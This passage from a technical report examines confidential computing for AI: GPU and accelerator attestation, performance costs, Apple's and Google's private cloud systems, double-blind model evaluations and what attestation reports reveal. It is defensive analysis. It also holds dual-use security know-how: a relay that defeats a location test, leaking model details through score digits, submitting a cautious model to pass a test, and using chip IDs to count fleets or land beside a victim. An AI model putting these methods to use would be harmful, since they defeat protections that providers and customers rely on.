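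The two reports also depend on each other because the GPU's report does not cover the driver, which runs on the processor, inside the virtual machine, and negotiates the session keys. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could sabotage the negotiation while the GPU's firmware measurements remained correct. The developer therefore has to make sure that the processor's attestation covers the driver.

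CENSUS found several other gaps:

- The GPU had to be switched to "ready" after every restart, but its attestation report did not show whether this had happened.
- CENSUS could not divide an H100 into isolated parts for different customers, a feature NVIDIA calls Multi-Instance GPU, and did not find out why.
- A newer driver than the deployment guide specified crashed the virtual machine. A developer might therefore have to wait for a compatible version before installing a security fix.
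- Google did not publish the source code of the virtual machine's firmware, so CENSUS could match its measurement but could not fully examine what it did.
- Intel can derive the private keys that certify its processors' quotes. It could in principle sign a false quote, though CENSUS considered this unlikely.

These results describe a preview in April 2025, and Google may have fixed some of the faults since. But a software fix would not close the last two gaps, which depend on what Google chooses to publish and how Intel manages its keys.

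### From one GPU to a whole rack

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) says that GPU confidential computing does not yet support workloads on more than one GPU. That claim relies on an earlier paper and is out of date.

After releasing the H100, NVIDIA introduced a mode called Protected PCIe, which places eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them in one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA also extended attestation to cover the switches as well as the GPUs. But to preserve performance, this mode leaves traffic over NVLink, the connection between the GPUs, unencrypted, so someone who can tap those links could read what the GPUs send one another.

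Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink traffic, but the software to use it arrived later. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer complained that NVLink disappeared when eight GPUs were put in a confidential virtual machine, and was told that support would come in a later release. A user eventually confirmed that eight B200s were working with the 590 driver. NVIDIA now lists confidential computing with encrypted NVLink for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid have run inference and training on such a system.

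A single Blackwell server can now protect a model spread across eight GPUs. Ansari's wider concern still partly applies, because training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of accelerators. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks the usual direct path from a GPU to a network card. Data bound for another server has to pass through the processor and the slower staging buffers instead, but they did not measure the slowdown.

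NVIDIA announced its next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, at the CES trade show in 2026, according to VentureBeat. The platform extends the protected area to an entire rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. A training run that needs several racks would still have to protect traffic between the racks.

### What the protection costs

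A developer might reject even a sound protection if it made the model much slower. Asad and Grunseid, who work at a company called Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads on one server with eight B200s, with confidential computing on and then off. They measured speed only and took the security for granted. Their results varied a great deal:

| Workload | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
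| Inference on one GPU, adapted software | About 1%, and 6.5% at worst |
| Inference on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, short answers | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The calculations inside the GPU barely slowed down at all. Almost all of the cost came from communication, in two forms.

The first is a delay each time the processor gives the GPU a command. A command took 3.45 microseconds with protection off and 15.7 with it on. In one test, popular inference software issued about 185 commands for each step of generating text. At about 12.25 extra microseconds per command, protection should add 2.27 milliseconds to each step, and Asad and Grunseid measured 2.28. A step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection, so the delay slowed text generation by about a third.

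Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands and submitting them together. In a synthetic test, a protected GPU took 2.41 times as long as an unprotected one when it received the commands separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it received them together. The very high losses on a single GPU had a related cause. Standard software copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. Moving the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all the loss.

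The second source of slowdown is the encryption of NVLink traffic, which reduced bandwidth by about 10 to 18%. Software cannot remove this overhead, but a developer can reduce the traffic. The GPUs exchange the most data while they read a prompt, so the average overhead per token is lower when the answer is long. Using four GPUs instead of eight for the same model halved the loss and kept 94% of the speed. Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange data constantly.

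NVIDIA tested a different model on eight B300s and advertised 98% of normal performance. Its detailed results show losses of 1% to 7.5%, so the advertised figure is near the favourable end. Even so, the two sets of measurements broadly agree, and they make speed a weak reason for refusing to offer confidential inference on current GPUs. A provider that hasn't adapted its software might accurately report a loss of over 30%, but it could fix this by adapting the software.

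Confidential mode also makes it harder for developers to diagnose problems in their own models. It disables NVIDIA's detailed profiling tools and restricts precise timers, because an attacker could use either to learn about protected data.

### Google, Amazon and AMD accelerators

By late 2025, Anthropic was using Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as NVIDIA's GPUs, and OpenAI had announced a deal with AMD. In early 2026, elsiejang1 surveyed the public documentation and found that, of the accelerators used by the leading American AI companies, only NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to have confidential computing on the chip itself.

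| Accelerator | What a customer could verify in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | The GPU's identity, firmware and settings |
| AMD Instinct | The GPU's identity and an encrypted connection to it, through the processor's TEE; no protected area inside the GPU |
| Google TPU | The confidential virtual machine on the processor, but not the TPU |
| Amazon Trainium | The software on the host, before it decrypts the weights, but not the chip |

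Google's seventh-generation TPU has a root of trust and secure boot, which help Google keep unauthorised firmware off the chip but do not by themselves give a customer any evidence of this. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that TPUs did not support confidential computing and suggested that more demand might lead the company to add it to its plans. Google DeepMind had already listed TPUs with confidential computing under the highest security level of its safety framework in May 2024.

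Amazon relies on its Nitro System, which isolates customers from one another and from Amazon's staff. A key server can use Nitro's attestation to decide whether to release the weights, but the attestation covers only the host, not the accelerator. AMD extends the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) to the GPU over the PCIe connection, so security depends heavily on the processor and the connection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this kind of design as a fallback that may leak information through side channels.

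elsiejang1 mainly faults TPUs and Trainium for not encrypting their memory. This seems a slightly unfair test, since the H100 does not encrypt its memory either. The more important difference is that an H100 can prove to a remote customer that the host is locked out of its memory, whereas a customer using a TPU or Trainium has to believe Google or Amazon. These products change quickly, and a developer choosing hardware at the end of 2026 should ask each vendor for a sample attestation from the accelerator itself.

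### Testing a GPU without the vendor's help

Many rented GPUs, especially consumer cards, offer no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a test that any customer can run without special access or the provider's cooperation. The test aims to determine whether the GPU is still the same one, whether it is the model the customer paid for, and roughly where it is.

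The test relies on the chip's physical layout. A GPU has many small processing units, and each takes a slightly different time to reach each part of the memory. A program measures these delays and maps them. The customer stores a summary of the map, along with hashes of the program and the data, in a small certificate that others can check without a GPU.

The map of an RTX 5090 was very stable, with the typical delay varying by only 0.09 clock cycles during six hours at full load. The test also distinguished that chip from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but the two are different products with different numbers of processing units. Alpay and Alpay did not test two chips of the same model, and rely on earlier research for the claim that such chips would also have different maps.

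The evidence is stronger for identifying the type of GPU. An older V100 showed one uniform memory system. The processing units fell into two groups of 66 on an H200 and two groups of 74 on a B200. Each B200 unit took about 278 cycles to reach memory on its own half of the chip and 308 to reach the other half. A provider that substituted a V100 for a B200 would have trouble reproducing that pattern just by changing the name the software displays.

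To estimate the location, computers in known places measure how long a signal takes to reach the server and return. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, which gives a maximum distance:

distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km per second

The nearest computer to the B200 recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, so the server could be no more than 79 km away. After discarding one impossible reading, Alpay and Alpay combined 168 measurements and placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre. They also ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. A provider can add delay to make a server seem further away, but it cannot speed up the signal to make the server seem closer.

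The provider could still put a relay in the claimed location and run the GPU somewhere else. Alpay and Alpay argue that the timing map prevents this because the relay cannot reproduce the original chip's map. Their argument is unconvincing because the location test measures the time to reach an open network port, and the GPU plays no part in that reply. A relay could answer the location test itself and pass the customer's program to a distant GPU, which would produce the correct map.

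The provider also controls the host that runs the program, so without a TEE it can alter the results. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their certificate proves nothing about firmware and protects no secrets, and they limit their conclusion to cooperative hosts. The test could catch a reseller that substitutes cheaper hardware, but a developer should not release the key to its weights based on this test.

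## How can customers judge attested software whose source is secret?

A measurement identifies software but doesn't show what it does, so a customer who can't read the source code needs other evidence. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program with a remote login, through which an administrator could change the code after the attestation.

AI companies have good reasons to keep some of this code secret, because the software that runs a model can reveal the model's architecture. Customers mainly need to know that the program won't store their data or send it elsewhere, and they don't need to know how the model works. A provider can offer evidence of how the program handles their data without publishing all the code.

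### Five ways to give a hash meaning

The fullest disclosure is public source code with a reproducible build. Ordinary build tools often add details such as the time and folder names, so two people who compile the same code can get different files and therefore different hashes. A reproducible build removes these differences. Trask and colleagues point out that not every customer needs to rebuild the software. Every honest person who does gets the same hash, so one person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

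A provider can also show the source only to the parties involved, under a confidentiality agreement. If the build is reproducible, those readers can confirm that the code they read is the code that runs. Everyone else has to rely on the readers' judgement.

The third option is to publish the binary, the compiled program that the machine runs. Anyone can hash it and compare the result with the attestation, so a reproducible build isn't necessary. Researchers then have to work out what the program does from its machine instructions, usually without the programmers' comments and names, and competitors can do the same. Analyzing machine instructions is much slower than reading source code, but it can reveal a backdoor added during the build.

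The last two methods disclose less. A provider can publish only the hashes of its software in a transparency log, or it can hide parts of the code and prove that those parts use only approved operations.

| Method | What the provider discloses | What a customer can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public source with a reproducible build | All the code | The machine runs this code | Whether readers missed a flaw |
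| Source shared with the parties | All the code, to a few readers | The same, for those readers | Whether others should trust the readers |
| Public binaries | The compiled program | The machine runs this program | Whether analysts missed a flaw |
| Hashes in a transparency log | Hashes | The provider has publicly recorded this release | What the software does |
| Hidden code with approved operations | The visible code and a list of operations | The hidden code cannot call functions outside the list | What the hidden code calculates |

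### How a transparency log works

Most transparency logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. Suppose a log contains four software releases, whose hashes are r1, r2, r3 and r4. The log's operator joins and hashes them in pairs, then does the same with the two results:

root = H(H(r1 || r2) || H(r3 || r4))

The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that the third release is in the log, it sends the customer's device r4 and H(r1 || r2). The device already has r3 from the attestation, so it can calculate the root and check it against the published one. Even for a log with a million releases, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. If the operator deleted or altered an old release, the root would no longer match. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in the older one.

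A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one of them only to its victim. Researchers can detect this, but only if someone compares the roots that different devices receive.

A provider can still release harmful software, but it must leave a permanent record of the release in the log. An investigator who later obtains a program can check whether it was the one in use.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

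The fullest public attempt to combine these methods is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple announced in 2024. It handles requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements:

- **Stateless computation.** A server may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards, even in logs.
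- **Enforceable guarantees.** Technical restrictions must enforce the promises, and the system must not depend for its privacy on outside parts such as load balancers, which distribute requests among servers.
- **No privileged access.** Apple's staff must have no way around the protections, even during an emergency.
- **Non-targetability.** An attacker must not be able to go after one person's data without attacking the whole system.
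- **Verifiable transparency.** Researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the servers run the same software.

The user's device enforces the last requirement. Before sending a request, it checks the attestations of several servers against Apple's public log. It then encrypts the request's key so that only servers running a listed release can decrypt it. If Apple installed an unlisted release on a server, the device would not send that server anything.

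The log is more useful because the load balancer can't steer a chosen person to a compromised server, a property called non-targetability. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address from Apple, and each request carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user, so the load balancer has no way to single out that person's requests. To spy on one user with modified software, Apple would have to put the modified release in the log and risk exposing it to everyone.

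Apple promises to publish the binaries of every production release, including the operating system and applications, within 90 days of the release entering the log, or when relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. Until then, devices may send data to software that outsiders know only by its hash. Apple cannot later substitute a cleaner program, because its hash would not match, but researchers might find a problem only after people have used the release for weeks.

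Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools that researchers receive, mainly a virtual research environment that runs Private Cloud Compute (PCC) software on an ordinary Mac with an Apple chip. Researchers can start a particular release, send requests to demonstration models, and modify or debug the software. The applications are identical to those on a real PCC server, but Apple had to adapt the kernel and the startup process. Apple also pays people who find flaws, up to $1 million for a remote attack that lets someone run code of their choice with any privileges.

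Apple publishes source code for only some components, including the code that creates and checks attestations and the program that filters the logs leaving a server. Its licence limits what researchers may do with the code. Apple also publishes unencrypted versions of two pieces of firmware that it normally encrypts: the startup loader and the software of the Secure Enclave, the security processor that guards the server's keys. Researchers have to analyse most of the rest as binaries.

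They also have to trust Apple on some things in its own data centres, where Apple designs the chips, certifies the servers' keys and writes the software on the devices that check them. In principle, it could certify a machine that reported false measurements. Apple has an outside observer monitor its hardware checks, and it commissioned an independent audit of its controls for setting up PCC servers. Those measures would make such a fraud harder, but a user's phone could not detect it from the attestation alone.

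### A flaw in the published software

In July 2026, the security company Sentry described a serious flaw in PCC. Apple paid Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, $150,000 for discovering it, according to Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the flaw was in the program that prepares a server as it starts. An attacker who could supply the server's startup configuration could write files with the highest level of access. Selmanaj used this to redirect the server's telemetry, the data it reports about its operation, to an outside machine.

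One check that could have prevented the attack was an empty function in Apple's published source code. A device that verified the server's attestation would have confirmed that the software was genuinely Apple's but would not have detected the missing check.

Selmanaj found the flaw using the virtual research environment, which is good evidence that Apple's disclosures help outsiders examine the system. The finding doesn't show how many flaws remain. It also isn't evidence that anyone stole a real user's data, because Selmanaj worked on a simulated server and the attack required control over the startup configuration.

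### Apple software in Google's data centres

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's own hardware. In June, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple still controls the PCC software, and its devices trust only software Apple has approved.

This arrangement divides powers that Apple holds alone in its own data centres. For any component that an attacker could use to extract user data, Apple requires the attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so someone who stole one vendor's signing key could not fake the whole attestation. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in the system so that nobody can secretly add another.

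The transparency extends below the confidential virtual machine to the host's software, which a typical confidential computing customer never sees. Google Cloud describes this software as open source and says it developed the code with Apple. This is more open than what CENSUS found in 2025, when Google had not published the source code of the virtual machine's firmware.

Apple introduced the protections gradually during a summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them. It promised to publish the binaries and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. The June announcement describes the design too briefly for outsiders to check it, but Apple planned an updated security guide for later in 2026.

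### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models for features on its Pixel phones. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review it in 2025. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that resembles PCC in several ways. Servers in TEEs handle the requests, relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly hide users' addresses, and the servers are not supposed to store user data.

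The biggest difference between Apple's and Google's systems in 2025 was who checked the attestation. An Apple device checks it directly, but a Pixel phone had only a built-in public key for Google's service. An internal Google system called Keystore held the matching private key and used it only for a server with a valid authorisation token. Another internal system, Borg Prime, issued the token after checking the server's attestation, so the phone relied on Google to have checked Google's own software.

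Anderson and colleagues concluded that this protected users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data, for instance by making Borg Prime authorise a modified server that sent a copy of each request elsewhere. They considered this power unavoidable because Google designs the TPUs that process the unencrypted data. As the previous section explained, customers could not obtain an attestation from a TPU at the time.

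Google also disclosed less than Apple. It published the hashes of its server programs before putting them into use, but described this as a first step and left outside inspection of the attestations for later releases. The reviewers had more access than the public, but they had no feasible way to confirm Google's statement that only three programs handled raw user data.

By September 2026, Google had moved closer to Apple's approach. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google had published an updated technical description, a public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to check that the software is authentic before they send personal data. Apple still has the stronger record of public scrutiny, because outsiders have been able to run its server software for about two years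 and have found a serious flaw in it.

Google also plans to have the service keep encrypted information between sessions. Until now, it has erased everything when a task ends. Only the user's devices will hold the keys, and a TEE will decrypt the information temporarily when the model needs it. Pogorelec notes that Google's examples, such as resuming a conversation on another device, are possibilities and not available features. The change would make the quality of the attested software more important, since a faulty program could leak months of personal history instead of a single request.

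### Testing a secret model with secret questions

PCC and Private AI Compute have to protect the user's data, but in some cases both the user and the model's owner have secrets to protect. An organisation that tests AI models for safety wants to keep its questions secret, because a model that has trained on them may get a misleadingly good score. It usually tests a commercial model by sending the questions to the owner's service, where the owner could read or accidentally store them. Trask and colleagues cite earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. The organisation could keep its questions from the owner by running the model on its own machines, but few owners would hand over the weights.

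Google, the nonprofit AVERI, the privacy organisation OpenMined and several partners tried a third option, announced in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model would answer the questions inside a TEE that neither side could look into. OpenMined had tested the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but that test used five sample questions and GPT-2, an old public model. The new pilot used a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

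The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. AVERI used a reserve set that no model had processed. It covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The test ran on Google Cloud in a confidential virtual machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100.

The procedure has several steps:

1. The model owner can supply a mock model so that the evaluator can prepare its code without seeing the real one.
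2. One party starts the TEE. This gives it the power to switch the machine off, but no other special powers.
3. Both parties check the attestation.
4. Each sends its code and private files to the TEE over an encrypted connection.
5. PySyft, OpenMined's software for controlling access to private data, shows each party the other's code, with any permitted redactions. It runs the code only after both approve.
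6. The approved recipients get the results, and the machine shuts down.

In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff assess them. The team ran a second evaluation with Singapore's AI safety institute, using private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

Both evaluations worked, but Trask and colleagues publish no scores, so their results show that such a test is possible but not how safely the model behaved. They put the loss of speed at less than 5%, but took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than measuring it in the pilot. Asad and Grunseid's later tests on newer GPUs suggest that the loss can be much larger with software that has not been adapted. The loss hardly matters for a short evaluation, though. The slowest part of the pilot was the human work of making legal agreements and reviewing code.

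### Hiding code behind an approved list

The parties also need a way to approve code that they aren't allowed to read in full. Trask and colleagues start by observing that even a secret program consists of smaller operations, and that the smallest are not secret. Every AI company adds and multiplies tables of numbers, and the secret is how it combines these operations.

A model owner can hide one layer of its model while showing the evaluator the rest of the program. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden part calls only functions on an approved list, such as addition and matrix multiplication from a public AI library. None of these functions can open a network connection or write to a place from which data could leave. The tool runs inside the TEE, and the attestation covers it, so the evaluator doesn't have to take the owner's word for the result. An evaluator can hide parts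 of its own testing code in the same way.

This method cleverly answers the customer's narrow question, but only if the tool detects every function that the hidden code could call. Python, the language commonly used with these libraries, lets a program look up functions by name while it runs, so the tool has to forbid indirect calls as well as direct ones.

The approved list also does not restrict what the hidden code calculates. An evaluator's code could, for example, encode information about the model in the last digits of a score. The model owner can reduce this risk by limiting the size and format of the results. The owner could also mislead the evaluator by submitting a specially cautious version of its model, which would perform well in the test and use only approved operations. The evaluator would need further evidence, such as matching hashes of the weights, to show that the tested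 model is the one the public uses.

The Gemini pilot didn't apply the method completely. Gemini relies on some of Google's proprietary code, and the team decided that rewriting it with public libraries would take too much engineering. Some of the code that handled AVERI's questions was therefore neither open to inspection nor restricted to the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI agreed to go ahead.

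### What protected the questions from Google?

Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider could break the protection only by colluding with the hardware manufacturer, so a customer who thinks collusion unlikely can trust the TEE. The argument is reasonable when the provider has little interest in the workload, but in this pilot Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and supplied the virtual machine's operating system, and its services signed and verified the attestation.

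| Part of the system | Supplier | What limited the evaluators' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's TEE | Intel | They relied on Google's service to verify the attestation |
| GPU's protected memory | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's firmware is closed |
| Operating system | Google | The source is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce the build |
| PySyft | OpenMined | They could examine the source |
| Software that runs Gemini | Google | They could not inspect all of it |

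Google's role in verification is the biggest weakness. Without Intel's help, Google could have started a modified operating system and signed a statement that the machine was running the approved one. Trask and colleagues describe an ideal procedure in which every participant checks the evidence independently, and they acknowledge that using Google's service requires participants to trust Google more.

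Google publishes the operating system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated its build process. But the build includes private signing keys, so nobody without them can produce an identical copy. An evaluator could therefore confirm that the machine was running Google's official release, but not that the release came from the published source.

The proprietary Gemini software had to read the questions in plaintext. It communicated with the rest of the system through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. Using these sockets does not stop a program from also opening a network connection, so the evaluators depended on the surrounding software to confine code they could not fully inspect.

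The questions still had considerable protection against accidents and individual employees. The TEE kept the host's administrators out of the memory, and the questions never went through Google's ordinary Gemini service, where a logging mistake could have put them into future training data. AVERI relied mainly on Google's honesty and fear of getting caught to keep the company from deliberately obtaining the questions. There is no sign that Google tried to do so, but its position in the pilot was much the same as the one NCC Group had identified in Private AI Compute.

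AVERI could remove part of this dependence by checking Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures itself. Google could make the operating system reproducible by adding its signatures after the build. AVERI and Google could also run the test on another company's cloud, so that the model owner is not also the cloud provider. Google would then have to trust the TEE to protect its weights. The pilot barely tested that risk because the weights stayed in Google's own data centres.

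### The layer that customers cannot rebuild

Even a completely open operating system runs on top of closed code. This code includes microcode, which controls how a processor carries out instructions, and sometimes the firmware of a separate security processor. Intel and AMD do not publish source for these layers that customers can rebuild, so an otherwise open TEE still contains software that its users cannot check.

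Trask and colleagues make three points in reply. First, the customer already has to trust the chip vendor, because the vendor's keys support the attestation. Second, the key that signs the attestation depends on the version numbers of this code, so a machine can't attest to a newer version than it has. Third, the code is the same for everyone who uses the hardware, so a cloud provider can't install a special version to attack one customer.

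The first point is correct about who the customer must trust, but it combines trust in the vendor's honesty with trust in its competence. The customer has to rely on both, because a vendor may guard its signing keys perfectly and still write microcode with a serious flaw.

The second point helps once somebody has found and fixed a flaw, because customers can then reject machines without the fix, but it provides no evidence about undiscovered flaws. It also depends on the chip's secrets being safe, which they were not on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors. A version number is weaker evidence than a hash, because a vendor could give two different signed programs the same number.

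The third point is a good argument that customers are protected from the cloud provider, which cannot sign its own microcode. It is less convincing when the threat is the vendor, or a government that can compel the vendor, because identical code can behave differently when it receives a particular input or runs on a particular chip. A hidden function could therefore reach every customer and affect only one. Wide distribution still makes such a function riskier for the vendor, since any researcher who found it on one machine could expose it everywhere.

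Apple's requirement for two independent roots of trust partly addresses this problem, because a dishonest vendor could not produce a complete false attestation alone. But the processor still has to work on decrypted data, and a second vendor's signature can't stop the first vendor's microcode from reading it.

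## How much does the evidence itself reveal?

Every attestation discloses something about the machine that signed it, even if the provider withholds its source code. The provider cannot prove its firmware is up to date, for example, without giving some indication of which firmware it runs. An AI developer that offers confidential inference may also pass the attestation on to every user, so a competitor or attacker may need only an account to read it.

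### What the reader learns

A January 2025 AMD specification lists every field of the SEV-SNP report. For TDX, much of the same information is in the certificate for the server's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). This certificate normally accompanies the quote, and Intel (2020) defines its contents. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a customer receives after NVIDIA's software checks a GPU's report.

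| What the reader learns | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Microcode and security firmware, now and at launch | Security version numbers for each component | Driver and GPU firmware |
| Hardware | Processor family, model and revision | The same, plus any custom version made for one buyer | GPU model |
| Settings | Multithreading, memory encryption, error-correcting memory, power measurement, debug mode | Debug mode; multithreading on servers with several processors | Secure boot, debug mode |
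| Unique identifier | Chip ID, which the provider can mask | Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), mandatory | Device ID |

None of these fields describes the provider's buildings, network, staff or management software. The version numbers are the most useful to an attacker, who can look up which flaws each version contains. AMD's newest report format makes this easier. According to Asad and colleagues, it records which security fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now, so a verifier can distinguish a machine that has applied a fix from one that only has newer firmware. Customers trying to avoid vulnerable machines and attackers looking for them can both use this field.

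The provider can reduce the risk by installing updates quickly. Hiding the versions would be a poor solution, because the key server in the earlier example needed the version number to refuse machine B.

enclaive's *Attestation Azure, GCP and AWS really implement* compares real AMD reports from three clouds. Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud were running version 219 of the processor's microcode, while Amazon's AWS was running version 220. AWS was also the only one to have switched on a feature that encrypts all of a server's memory, whatever the operating system requests. These are small details, but a customer who collected reports for a year could work out how quickly each company installs its updates.

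The evidence also reveals a little about the customer. AMD's firmware gives each virtual machine a report ID that lasts for the machine's lifetime, so anyone with two reports can tell whether they came from the same machine. If the customer signed the expected measurement in advance, the report contains a hash of the customer's public key, so anyone with the reports can link all the machines launched with that key.

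### Can a provider hide which chip it is using?

AMD lets a provider replace the chip ID in a report with zeros, but the report's usual signature can still identify the chip. The usual signing key is unique to the chip, and AMD's certificate for that key contains the chip ID. Another setting fills the signature field with zeros, but the customer can't verify an unsigned report.

AMD's solution is a different signing key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD keeps a secret seed for each cloud company enrolled in the scheme and derives the company's keys from it. The certificate shows which company the report came from but not which chip. AMD still learns the chip ID, because the cloud company has to supply it when requesting a key.

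AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* says that servers shared by several customers use the VLEK, while Dedicated Hosts, physical servers reserved for one customer, use the chip's own key. This division is sensible because a customer who rents a whole server learns little about the rest of the fleet from that server's chip ID. enclaive found that Azure and Google Cloud both left the chip ID visible.

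Intel gives providers less choice. Its specification requires the PPID in every PCK certificate, and the PPID stays the same after a firmware update. Intel encrypts the PPID when a server requests its certificate, but the certificate contains the PPID unencrypted. Rezabek and colleagues point out that every Intel confidential virtual machine can access its processor's PPID.

### Counting a provider's machines

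An identifier that never changes can reveal how many machines a provider has. Suppose a competitor starts 200 confidential virtual machines at once, and the provider places each on a different chip. The competitor records the chip IDs, shuts the machines down, and starts another 200 a week later. This time, 20 of the 200 chips are ones it has already seen. Since a tenth of the second group had appeared in the first, the first 200 chips probably make up about a tenth of the fleet:

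machines ≈ 200 × 200 / 20 = 2,000

Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations. It depends on several assumptions, and a cloud could easily break them:

- The fleet must stay the same between the two samples. If the provider replaced many machines during the week, there would be fewer repeats and the estimate would be too high.
- Every chip must have the same chance of selection. If the provider tends to return customers to machines they have used before, there will be too many repeats and the estimate will be too low.
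- Each identifier must correspond to one machine, although some servers have more than one processor.
- The result covers only the machines that the competitor could have reached, perhaps those of one type in one region.

Chance also affects the estimate. With exactly 2,000 machines and random selection, the number of repeats would usually fall between 12 and 28, which gives estimates from about 3,300 down to 1,400 machines. Even a rough figure could help a competitor or an investor, who could multiply it by the number of GPUs in each server to estimate the provider's capacity.

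This is mainly a commercial risk, but the identifiers could also help an attacker. Some attacks work only from the same physical server as the victim, and an attacker who knew the victim's chip ID could keep starting virtual machines until one ran on that chip.

Masking the identifier would prevent both, but some customers want to see it. An attestation does not normally show whether a machine is in a guarded data centre or in the home of someone who can tamper with it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation managing a machine sign a certificate containing the machine's chip ID. The verifier checks that this ID matches the one in the attestation, which took about 5 milliseconds in tests on TDX. In this design, the organisation publishes the certificates to verifiers. If a provider published them all in one place, a competitor could count them. The provider could avoid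 this by sending each certificate only with the attestation from the machine it covers.

The VLEK is a partial compromise because it identifies the cloud company without identifying the chip. But Sakurai notes that AMD intends it for cloud companies and that it works only with SEV-SNP.

### Proving that a chip is genuine without naming it

Cryptographers have developed ways to hide the machine's identity without relying on a cloud company's key. The simplest would be to give every chip the same signing key, so that their signatures look alike. *Confidential Computing across Edge-to-Cloud for Machine Learning* (2023) explains that an attacker who extracted the key from one chip could then impersonate all of them. The vendor would also need a way to reject the compromised chip without knowing which one it was. The VLEK has a milder version of this weakness, because someone who stole one could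 sign reports that appeared to come from any machine in that cloud company's fleet.

A group signature avoids the shared secret. The chip vendor gives each chip a different private key but publishes a single public key that verifies signatures from all of them. The verifier learns that some genuine chip signed the report, but not which one. Direct anonymous attestation applies this idea to hardware. If a chip's private key leaks, the vendor can add it to a list, and verifiers can test whether a signature came from a listed key without identifying any other chip. Customers still have to trust the vendor to admit only genuine chips to the group.

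Intel once used such a scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID, for SGX. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes how Intel later adopted the data centre system that TDX also uses, in which each platform has its own certificate. Attestation on Intel's current AI servers therefore reveals more about the individual machine than the older method did.

Group signatures hide which chip is being used, but not its firmware or settings. Property-based attestation would hide those as well. The machine would prove that it has a certain property, such as a fix for a particular flaw, without reporting that it runs firmware version 7. Someone has to decide which versions have that property and sign a certificate for them, and the customer has to trust that judgement. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all report versions or hashes instead. AMD also reports which fixes are active, which resembles a list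 of properties, but this hides nothing because the same report includes the exact version numbers.

A zero-knowledge proof could hide almost everything. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data that make it true. The provider would keep the attestation secret and prove a statement about it, for example:

> This attestation has a valid signature from a genuine chip, contains your nonce and the approved measurement, and shows firmware version 7 or higher.

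A proof of this kind would show the customer that the version was at least 7 without revealing the exact number. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests using one to show that a machine runs in a cloud company's data centre without naming the company. Each cloud company would have to keep a list of its processors' identifiers (PPIDs), and customers would have to trust the lists, the chip vendor and the software that checks the proof. This remains a proposal, and the formats that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA specify have no place for such a proof.

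All of these methods make it harder to notice when a thief uses a stolen key to forge reports from many machines. A customer who could see the chip ID might notice that a thousand supposedly different machines all reported the same one.

### Passing on only a verdict

In practice, AI hardware uses a simpler method, in which the provider sends the full evidence to a verification service and the customer receives the service's signed result. The result may be as short as "passed", in which case the customer learns nothing about versions or identifiers. The service still sees all the evidence, so it must keep it confidential and judge it honestly.

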